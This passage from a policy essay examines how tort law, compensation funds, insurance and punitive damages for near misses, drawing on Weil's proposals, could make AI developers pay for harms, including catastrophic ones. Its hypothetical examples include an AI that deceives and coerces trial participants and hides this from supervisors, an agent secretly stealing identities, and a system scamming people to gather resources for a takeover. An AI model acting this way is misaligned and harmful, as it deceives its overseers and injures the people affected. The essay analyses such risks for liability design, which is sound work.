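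Erdélyi and Erdélyi point out that recovering money from a developer requires a legal inquiry, which adds delay and expense. The delay matters less once the fund has paid the victims. A fund that had to prove carelessness would give developers the same incentives as negligence law. If the law let the fund recover without proving fault, the developer would in effect be strictly liable. Neither kind of recovery would work against a bankrupt developer.

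Haykel also suggests letting victims sue over serious harm, as American no-fault motor laws do. A threshold based on each victim's loss would not allow suits over the payment agent, because nobody lost more than $300. Lawmakers could base the threshold on the total harm from one flaw, but someone would then have to show that the losses had a common cause.

None of the four funds is well suited to a catastrophe. Haykel sets catastrophic harm aside. Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought it a "highly remote possibility" that a crisis would exhaust their schemes, but they wrote years before AI agents began hacking outside organisations. Tran (2026) considers layered funding like that of the Paris Convention, which requires at least €700m from private insurance, €500m from national funds and €300m from member states jointly. The €1.5bn total is a small fraction of the damage from Fukushima.

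### Audits and incident reports

Erdélyi and Erdélyi want each company's contribution to reflect its risk and suggest borrowing methods that financial regulators use. A fund could use past claims to rate a developer's risk of causing frequent harms, such as wrongful payments, but it would need audits to rate the risk of rare ones.

Haykel's criticisms of the legal defence offered in a California bill, SB 813, show what could go wrong with these audits. Under the bill's May 2025 version, private organisations would certify developers, and certified developers would have a defence against some injury suits. The certifiers would need developers as clients, so they might compete by being lenient. Their methods could also become obsolete within weeks or months.

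A fund could reduce the first problem by hiring the auditors itself, since it would bear the cost of a lenient audit. The second is harder to solve. If passing an audit cuts a developer's levy by $2m, the developer will spend up to $2m on passing, even if this does nothing for safety. To reward the search for unknown flaws, auditors would have to judge how well a developer looks for them as well as how its system performs on a fixed set of tests.

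Haykel also considers giving immunity only to developers that accept audits and join a fund. Victims would then depend heavily on the quality of the audits. A more limited immunity would block claims from customers who chose to use the system but let bystanders sue, which would preserve liability where market pressure is weakest.

A new fund would have little data for setting its rates, so Haykel recommends a federal programme for reporting AI incidents. Tran expects companies to be more open about their mistakes if a fund handles the claims, and thinks regulators could use the claims to spot recurring dangers. But companies would become less open if every report raised their levy. If reporting a fault adds $1m to the levy, and a concealed fault has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment must exceed $5m for reporting to be cheaper.

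Compulsory reports could also cover near misses, which are incidents that did little harm but revealed a flaw that could have done great harm. A fund that rated developers only by the claims it had paid would ignore near misses. If the fund counted them, it could raise a developer's levy before a disaster happened, but it would have to estimate how much harm each flaw might have done.

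## Punitive damages for AI near misses

A fund that raised a developer's levy after a near miss would have to estimate how much worse the incident could have been. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make that estimate and charge the developer accordingly. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the most extreme form of the judgment-proof problem, a catastrophe that leaves no solvent developer to pay and perhaps no court to hear the claim. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in cases like the false police tip, where the harm is small enough for the developer to pay for but reveals the same danger. Developers should then expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

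### Damages above the victim's loss

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation for the loss. American courts generally require malice or recklessness, such as ignoring a known and serious risk. Many lawyers see these awards mainly as a way to express society's disapproval.

Polinsky and Shavell gave an economic argument for punitive damages that does not depend on malice. If injurers often escape liability, those held liable should pay more. Suppose a company causes $1m of harm and has a 25% chance of being held liable. Total damages should be $4m, of which $3m is punitive, so that the company expects to pay $1m. Weil points out in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that courts have not followed this advice.

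Polinsky and Shavell's rule uses punitive damages to account for harm that happened but went unpunished. Weil would also charge developers for harm that has not happened, because it would be too late to charge them if it did.

### The clinical trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it recruits some through deception and coercion and hides this from its human supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. Weil considers this a near miss, because a system with larger ambitions might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage. The people who deployed the system could not have been sure the failure would be this mild.

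*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives a numerical example. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average, which is an expected harm of $2bn. Each participant would receive $20m in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

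Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. In the example it is $2bn.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, here $100,000.
- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for, here $10m.
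- EP is an elasticity, which measures how strongly precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the harms that the developer could pay for.

The example treats every participant alike, so EP divided by EA is 1. If instead half of the $10m came from deception, with an elasticity of 1, and half from ordinary dosing errors, with an elasticity of 0.2, the average elasticity would be 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33.3m and each victim of a dosing error about $6.7m, and the total would still be $2bn.

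A developer cannot easily lower this total by reducing small harms. If it halved the number of victims but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, the 50 remaining victims would receive $40m each, and the total would still be $2bn. It would save $1bn by halving the catastrophic risk.

### How common near misses must be

The $2bn award gives the right incentive only if the developer was certain to face it. If the trial had a 10% chance of harming its participants, the expected payable harm was $1m, and the court would have to award $20bn for the developer's expected payment to be $2bn. Weil thinks CT should be fairly easy to estimate, because a court can work out how much payable harm the system actually did. But a court that used the actual $10m would award only $2bn, making the developer's expected payment $200m. The court therefore also needs to know how likely the near miss was.

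The rarer near misses are, the larger each award must be, until the developer cannot pay it either. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are ten, the limit is ten times that loss. Weil told AXRP that current policies reach about $10bn, which would put the limits at $10tn and $100bn. The 2024 paper assumed an insurable loss of $1tn. Weil now suggests starting with a low figure and raising it for developers that prove they can buy more cover.

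Some catastrophes may come without any near misses. The proposal relies on dangerous systems revealing the danger while they are still too weak, too impatient or too narrow in their aims to do great damage. For example, a system might scam people online to gather resources for a takeover, and its operators might shut it down in time. A system able to wait for a better opportunity would leave no early victims to sue. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that near-miss damages would not work against such a danger and suggests that governments might then have to approve systems before release, as they do drugs.

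Weil adds that punitive damages can motivate developers even if no near miss occurs, as long as developers expect to be sued if one does. This is true in theory, but developers disagree widely about how dangerous their systems are, and a developer that expects no near misses has no reason to fear the awards.

### Removing the symptom

Developers might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil describes a company whose tests suggest that a new model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company could quickly train the model to stop the behaviour it noticed, but this would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. More expensive options include retraining the model or waiting until researchers understand such systems better.

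Suppose the expected harm from a catastrophe is $2bn, the chance of a near miss is 20%, and the developer can pay at most $10bn. The right award is then also $10bn. A $5m patch would cut the chance of a near miss to 2% without reducing the catastrophic risk. The right award would rise to $100bn, but victims could still collect only $10bn, so the developer's expected payment would fall from $2bn to $200m. Retraining the model for $500m might remove 90% of the catastrophic risk and lower the expected payment as much as the patch would, but the developer would choose the patch because it costs less.

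Weil acknowledged this problem in an online discussion. Weil's answer was to allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, and to give the elasticity heavy weight in the formula. This would concentrate the awards on the incidents most closely linked to a catastrophe. But if the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm is a cheap patch that barely reduces the large risk, the elasticity is close to zero and the developer would owe little in punitive damages. The developer would then have less reason to hide the small harm, but also less reason to fix its underlying cause.

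The published formula also does not quite do what Weil's answer requires. It divides each harm's elasticity (EP) by the average (EA), so if every payable harm has the same weak link to a catastrophe, the ratio is still 1 and the developer owes the full $2bn. A legislature would have to decide whether a weak link should reduce the total or only change how the plaintiffs share it.

### Putting a figure on a catastrophe that did not happen

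To estimate N, Weil suggests that technical researchers list the ways in which a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If those chances were 10% and 0.1%, and the catastrophe would cost $1tn, that pathway would add $100m to N. The total across all pathways is a minimum, since the researchers may have missed some. They would also look for warning signs such as deception or resistance to being shut down. Courts would need separate research on elasticity, which few other AI policies require.

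N should reflect what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. A near miss can help researchers choose which pathways to study, but they should not raise their estimates because the near miss happened.

Even with this help, jurors would have to choose between experts who disagree enormously. If one expert puts the chance of a $1tn catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, N is either $1bn or $1m. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to how much they expect to pay. This works only if developers can afford the awards. If juries awarded $40bn in one case out of twenty and nothing in the others, the average award would be $2bn, but a developer with $10bn would expect to pay only $500m.

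Weil also argues that regulators cannot avoid estimating these risks, and must do so earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), and read it as treating injury law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. The argument is a fair point about setting the right level of safety, but a regulator can require a plainly worthwhile test without deciding whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

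The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed "foom liability", a similar scheme with less room for judgment. "Foom" is slang for an AI system rapidly improving itself beyond human control. Hanson would check each harmful incident against a list of features that could lead to human extinction, and a fixed formula would increase the punitive damages for each feature present. Weil objects that many of the features are matters of degree and that the formula weights them equally without good reason. Hanson's scheme would be easier to apply but would track the size of the danger less closely.

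Trout doubts that near-miss damages would send a clear signal, because developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on research. Trout, whose plans for a nuclear-style insurance scheme also cover risks too large for private insurers, would instead charge developers a government fee for each large training run, whether or not a near miss had occurred. The fee would be based on a regular survey of experts. To reward honesty, the survey would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Weil's objection to such taxes is that nobody can measure a system's risk well enough before it fails, so a tax might fall on careful and careless developers alike.

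### Knowledge and punitive damages

Existing punitive damages law can penalize a company for learning about its own risks, because proof that it knew of a danger helps to show recklessness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and that strict liability would not fix this. Weil's proposal would solve part of the problem by removing the recklessness requirement, so a developer could owe punitive damages for a danger it had never looked for. But N would still depend partly on what the developer knew, so an alarming internal test could raise the award if the developer went ahead anyway.

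Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence to strict liability for developers that a catastrophe would bankrupt, for much the same reason as Shavell. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1tn has no reason to prefer a release with a 1% chance of causing $1tn of damage to one with a 1% chance of causing $5tn. Under Weil's formula, N would be $10bn for the first release and $50bn for the second, but the formula would apply only if a near miss gave someone the chance to sue.

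### Insurance before deployment

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. A regulator would test a model for dangerous capabilities, estimate the worst harm it could do and set the amount of coverage required. The developer could deploy the model only if it found an insurer whose price it could afford, or investors willing to put up enough capital instead. Like Trout, Weil wants insurance partly because some developers underestimate the danger.

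Insurers would need the same uncertain risk estimates as courts. They would also save money if the developer suppressed near misses, so they might reward a superficial patch as readily as a fix to the underlying problem. Cost could also be an obstacle. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make insurance so expensive that it hurts the people it is meant to protect.

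### Legal obstacles

In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensatory damages. American courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples because the Constitution guarantees due process, although some precedents support them. Courts would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil does not expect them to, but a state legislature could drop it by statute. The multiple would be just as high, but Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem because developers would have had fair warning.

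The way American law values deaths creates another difficulty. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. If a court applied this rule literally, the damages for a sudden and painless human extinction would be zero, because no relatives would survive. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but recommends changing the law so that N does not undervalue deaths.

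Political support may be hard to find too. Weil concedes that when legislatures reform injury law, they almost always make it harder to sue.

### Bills in 2025 and 2026

No American legislature appears to have adopted damages for near misses. Weil has had more success with strict liability, the less radical part of the 2024 paper. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design. For example, an AI agent asked to start a profitable internet business might secretly steal people's identities. Under the bill, the victims could recover damages from the model's developer if the same conduct by a human would be grounds for a lawsuit, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. They would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

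Weil argued for strict liability again in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, but has not abandoned punitive damages. The 2024 paper, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, has both strict liability and punitive damages in its new title.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, also treats the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Developers would be strictly liable and could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. But the bill applies only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1bn of property damage within a year or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. In 2024, Weil criticised Anthropic's proposal to hold developers liable only after a catastrophe, because by then they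 might be unable to pay. The same objection applies to this bill, which doesn't require insurance. The bill would not cover the clinical trial, with its 100 injured participants and $10m of harm, so the victims would have to rely on existing law.

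## One hidden flaw under each regime

An invented case can show how near-miss damages compare with the other rules. Suppose a new AI model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the developer releases the model with the flaw, there is a 1% chance that it will kill 50,000 people. At $10m per life, that is $500bn of harm. An audit costs $40m and finds the flaw, if there is one, 80% of the time. A repair costs another $60m and removes the danger completely, but the developer can't repair a flaw it hasn't found. The model is valuable enough to release either way.

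The audit's benefit to society far exceeds its cost. The developer pays $40m for it and has an 8% chance of also paying for the repair, so it expects to spend $44.8m. Expected harm falls by $400m, from $500m to $100m.

The figure of $10m per life is close to the $9.1m that the US Department of Transportation used in 2015 to decide whether safety rules were worth their cost. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains how economists arrive at such figures. If each year workers receive an extra $910 for a job with a one in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1m for the one death expected among them.

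### When the developer would pay for the audit

The table shows how much the developer must stand to lose before it acts. The last row assumes that an unrepaired flaw causes a near miss half the time.

| Rule | Developer repairs a flaw it knows about if | Developer pays for the audit if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Victims could collect more than $6bn | Victims could collect more than $56bn |
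| Negligence, with damages paid in full | A court is more than 1.2% likely to call leaving the flaw careless | A court is at least 9% likely to call skipping the audit careless |
| Schedule, paid by the developer | It pays more than $120,000 per death | It pays more than $1.12m per death |
| Flat levy | Never | Never |
| Charge for each near miss | The charge is above $120m | The charge is above $1.12bn |

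A developer needs a much stronger incentive to search for a flaw than to repair it. Once the developer knows about the flaw, it faces a 1% chance of catastrophe, which it can eliminate by spending $60m. Before the audit, the chance is only 0.1%, and the audit lowers it to 0.02%. Under strict liability, a developer with $20bn would therefore repair the flaw if somebody pointed it out, but would not pay to look for it.

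Even a developer that could pay $500bn might not owe that much. Courts compensate families largely for lost earnings, which Viscusi puts at about a tenth of the value regulators place on a worker's life. If courts awarded $1m per death, the developer would owe $50bn for the catastrophe, too little to justify the audit.

Under negligence, a developer that runs the audit and repairs what it finds owes nothing, even if the audit missed the flaw. One that skips the audit expects to pay $500m multiplied by the chance that a court would find the omission careless, so a 9% chance is enough to make the audit worthwhile. If damages were $1m per death, the chance would have to be about 90%.

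A developer could easily put the chance below 9% if none of its rivals ran such audits. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) points out that a whole industry can miss a worthwhile precaution because no single firm gains enough from investigating it. Hemel therefore wants courts to look beyond industry custom. Juries are also hard to predict in such cases. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi) found that mock jurors made especially large errors when applying the negligence standard to accidents that were unlikely but caused great losses.

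A court might also excuse the catastrophe as a freak accident. Shavell gives the example of a dog that swallows nitroglycerin left at a mining site and explodes, injuring people nearby. Courts sometimes excuse the injurer in such cases because nobody could have foreseen the accident. Shavell objects that this gives injurers less reason to learn about risks, and that any accident looks almost impossible when described in enough detail.

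Under a schedule of $250,000 per death, the amount the American vaccine programme pays, the developer would owe $12.5bn after a catastrophe, and the audit would reduce its expected payments by only $10m. That schedule would still be high enough to make the developer repair a flaw it already knew about. Pakistan's diya, about $35,000 per death, would be too low to make it do even that.

A flat levy costs the developer the same whether or not it runs the audit. A fund could change this by cutting the levy by more than $44.8m for developers that run it.

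Under a mutual insurer, the developer's rivals would together have a stronger incentive than the developer to have the audit done. If five developers shared losses equally up to the $200bn cap that Trout suggests, each would owe $40bn after the catastrophe. The audit would reduce the responsible developer's expected payments by about $32m, which is less than the audit costs, but would reduce the five developers' combined expected payments by about $160m.

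Charging for near misses requires much smaller sums, because in this example near misses are 50 times as common as catastrophes. The audit lowers the chance of a near miss by four percentage points, so a charge of $1.12bn would make it worthwhile. A court would have to set the charge at about $10bn to make the developer pay for the whole expected harm. If near misses were no more common than catastrophes, even the smaller charge would rise to $56bn. The calculation also assumes that the developer can't prevent near misses with a cheap patch that leaves the flaw in place.

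### A less effective audit

These results depend heavily on how well the audit works. If it cost the same but found the flaw only 20% of the time, it would still prevent $100m of expected harm for $41.2m, so it would still be worthwhile for society.

Under strict liability, the developer would now pay for the audit only if it stood to lose more than $206bn. A schedule would have to charge it more than $4.12m per death, and a near-miss charge would have to exceed $4.12bn. These figures are nearly four times as high as before because the developer gains only when the audit finds the flaw.

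Under negligence, the required chance of a court calling the omission careless falls slightly, to 8.2%. The developer escapes liability by running the audit, whether or not it finds anything. If courts make a careless developer pay only for deaths that the audit would have prevented, the required chance rises to 11.2% for the better audit and 41.2% for the weaker one.

Negligence therefore gives the developer a reason to buy the cheapest audit that a court would accept. If such an audit cost $5m and found the flaw 20% of the time, the developer would expect to spend $6.2m on the audit and any repair, instead of $44.8m with the better audit. The developer would save $38.6m, while expected harm to the public would be $300m higher.

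### Which rules reward learning about a risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a general version of this problem, in which a company does not know whether its activity is dangerous but can find out at a fixed cost, for example through laboratory tests. According to the summary in *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), strict liability leads the company to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Negligence does so only if the court defines due care in certain ways.

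The next table shows the results of applying several definitions to the original audit, assuming that courts apply each rule correctly and the developer pays in full.

| To avoid liability, the developer must | Expected cost without the audit | Expected cost with the audit | Does it audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause no harm (strict liability) | $500m | $144.8m | Yes |
| Run every worthwhile audit and repair what it finds | $500m | $44.8m | Yes |
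| Make every repair that a worthwhile audit would have prompted | $400m | $44.8m | Yes |
| Repair every flaw it knows about | $0 | $44.8m | No |
| Repair every flaw, known or unknown | $500m | $144.8m | Yes |

A developer that only has to repair known flaws does best by not looking for flaws. Requiring it to repair unknown flaws as well has the same effect as strict liability in this example, because the repair removes all the danger. Shavell found that this broader requirement does not generally give the right incentive. When care leaves some danger, a company that meets the standard is not liable for the remaining harm, so information about the risk can be worth more to the company than to society.

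In Shavell's model, negligence gives the right incentive if the court asks whether the company should have investigated, or what a worthwhile investigation would have led it to do. Both questions require the court to work out what an investigation that never took place would have found. For a new kind of AI system, even the developer's own staff might disagree about that.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) show in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that a risk-averse company may prefer not to know how dangerous its activity is, under either strict liability or negligence. In the example, full cover under strict liability would cost $500m for an unaudited model and $5bn for a model with a known flaw. A $60m repair avoids the higher premium, so the audit is still worthwhile. If the flaw had no repair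 and the model was too valuable to withdraw, an audit would replace a certain $500m premium with an 8% chance of a $5bn premium and a 92% chance of one of about $109m. The average is the same, but a risk-averse company would choose the certain premium. A developer unsure whether it could repair a flaw may therefore avoid an audit.

Goeschl and Pfrommer argue that negligence can be better than strict liability when people can learn about a danger only by using the technology. They cite a study finding that more than half of approved drugs had serious side effects that clinical trials missed. Strict liability may stop anyone from using a technology whose expected harm exceeds its immediate benefits, even if what people learned from using it would be valuable later. Under negligence, a court in their model can set due care high enough to discourage users who would gain little, while the rest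 use the technology and reveal how dangerous it is.

This is a reasonable argument for releasing a system whose early failures would be small. It is much weaker for a system with the hidden flaw, because the first sign of the danger could be the deaths of 50,000 people.

### Juries and companies that studied a risk

A company may also avoid studying a danger because a jury could take the study as proof that the company knowingly accepted deaths, and award higher damages as punishment.

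Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, tested this with 489 adults eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that had decided not to improve a car's electrical system. The change would have cost $40m, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company had already paid $800,000 in ordinary damages and corrected later models. Participants read standard jury instructions, then decided whether to award punitive damages and how much.

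Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up with 206 people that Viscusi (2002) added in *Punitive Damages*.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis, because it did not think the risk was significant | 85% | $1m |
| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5m |
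| An analysis that valued each life at $3m, the safety regulator's figure at the time | No lower | $10m |
| An analysis by a staff engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3m |
| An analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1m |

The company left out the same safety improvement in every version, so the analysis itself appears to have raised the awards. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's value of a life as a figure they had to exceed. Explaining the purpose of the analysis brought the median award back down to $1m, but no lower than if the company had done no analysis.

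The participants may have been right to object to the decision. The improvement would have cost $40m and prevented $30m of harm at $3m per life, or $91m at the later figure of $9.1m. This does not explain why they punished the company more heavily for using a higher value of life. However, they were responding to short written descriptions, while real jurors would hear evidence from both sides and discuss it with one another.

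MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the results unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. In the Pinto case, a jury awarded $125m in punitive damages over a fire after a rear-end collision, later cut to $3.5m. The lawyers used a Ford study that weighed the cost of preventing fires against the value of the lives saved, though the study was about rollovers. In 1999 another jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8bn in punitive damages over a fuel tank fire. Moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per vehicle, and a GM analysis had put the benefit at no more than $2.40. GM had valued each life at only $200,000, and Viscusi calculates that a proper value would have raised the benefit to $77. The GM jury may therefore have been punishing a bad decision as well as the company's willingness to put a price on lives.

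The evidence that such verdicts stop companies from investigating is indirect. GM later told its staff not to use words such as "defect" and "safety" in reports. In 2014 it recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that it linked to 13 deaths. Its 315-page report on the failure mentioned no safety studies of the switch. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits shaped GM's culture, but accepts that nobody has established the link.

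The companies in the experiments left the danger in place, but a developer that found the hidden flaw would probably repair it, since $60m would remove $5bn of expected harm. Its legal risk would come from any lesser flaws that the audit found but that were not worth repairing. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay $100bn would gain $35.2m from the audit, after the expected cost of the audit and repair. It would skip the audit if records of the lesser flaws raised its expected punitive damages in other cases by more than that.

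Fault-based liability therefore gives a developer an incentive to search for the flaw if it expects to pay damages for failing to look, unless it expects that searching would increase what it has to pay.

Viscusi proposes protecting companies that follow the federal government's methods and use the Department of Transportation's value of life. If a company's analysis showed that a safety measure was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in court, but the victim could not introduce it separately. This would make it safer for companies to write down risks. The proposal would be harder to apply to AI, because the result of the analysis could depend on a guess about how likely a catastrophe is. The $60m repair is worthwhile if the flaw has more than a 0.012% chance of causing the catastrophe, so a developer that estimated the chance at 0.01% could leave the flaw in place and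 keep its protection.

### The seven existing systems compared

The table summarizes the main rules of the seven existing systems. Its last column shows how each treats harm outside its lists or limits.

| System | What triggers payment | Amount | Who pays | Right to sue | Unlisted or excluded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workers' compensation | An injury arising from work | Part of lost wages, with a schedule for many permanent injuries, plus medical bills | The employer, usually through insurance | Not the employer, but product makers remain liable | Early laws excluded most slow diseases |
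| US vaccine programme | A listed injury within a set period, or proof that the vaccine caused it | Assessed losses, with limits for pain and a fixed sum for death | Vaccine buyers or makers, through a flat tax | After a petition, but not over design | The claimant must prove causation |
| Diya | Direct harm, or wrongful indirect harm | A fixed tariff | The injurer, a group or an insurer | The victim or family claims the diya | A judge sets a share of the full diya |
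| No-fault accident schemes | An accident of a covered kind | Medical costs and lost income, with limits in US states | A public fund or the victim's own insurer | Almost none in New Zealand and Quebec; above a threshold in US states | Ordinary liability may still apply |
| Medical negligence | Harm from care below the professional standard | Assessed losses, with caps in some US states | The doctor or hospital, usually through insurance | Yes | No list; the patient must prove negligence |
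| Strict product liability | Harm from a defective product | Assessed losses | The manufacturer or its insurer | Yes | No list, but courts may excuse undiscoverable dangers |
| US nuclear liability | Harm from a nuclear accident | Assessed losses up to a total cap | Insurers, then all reactor operators | Yes, but only the operator bears the liability | No list; Congress decides on losses above the cap |
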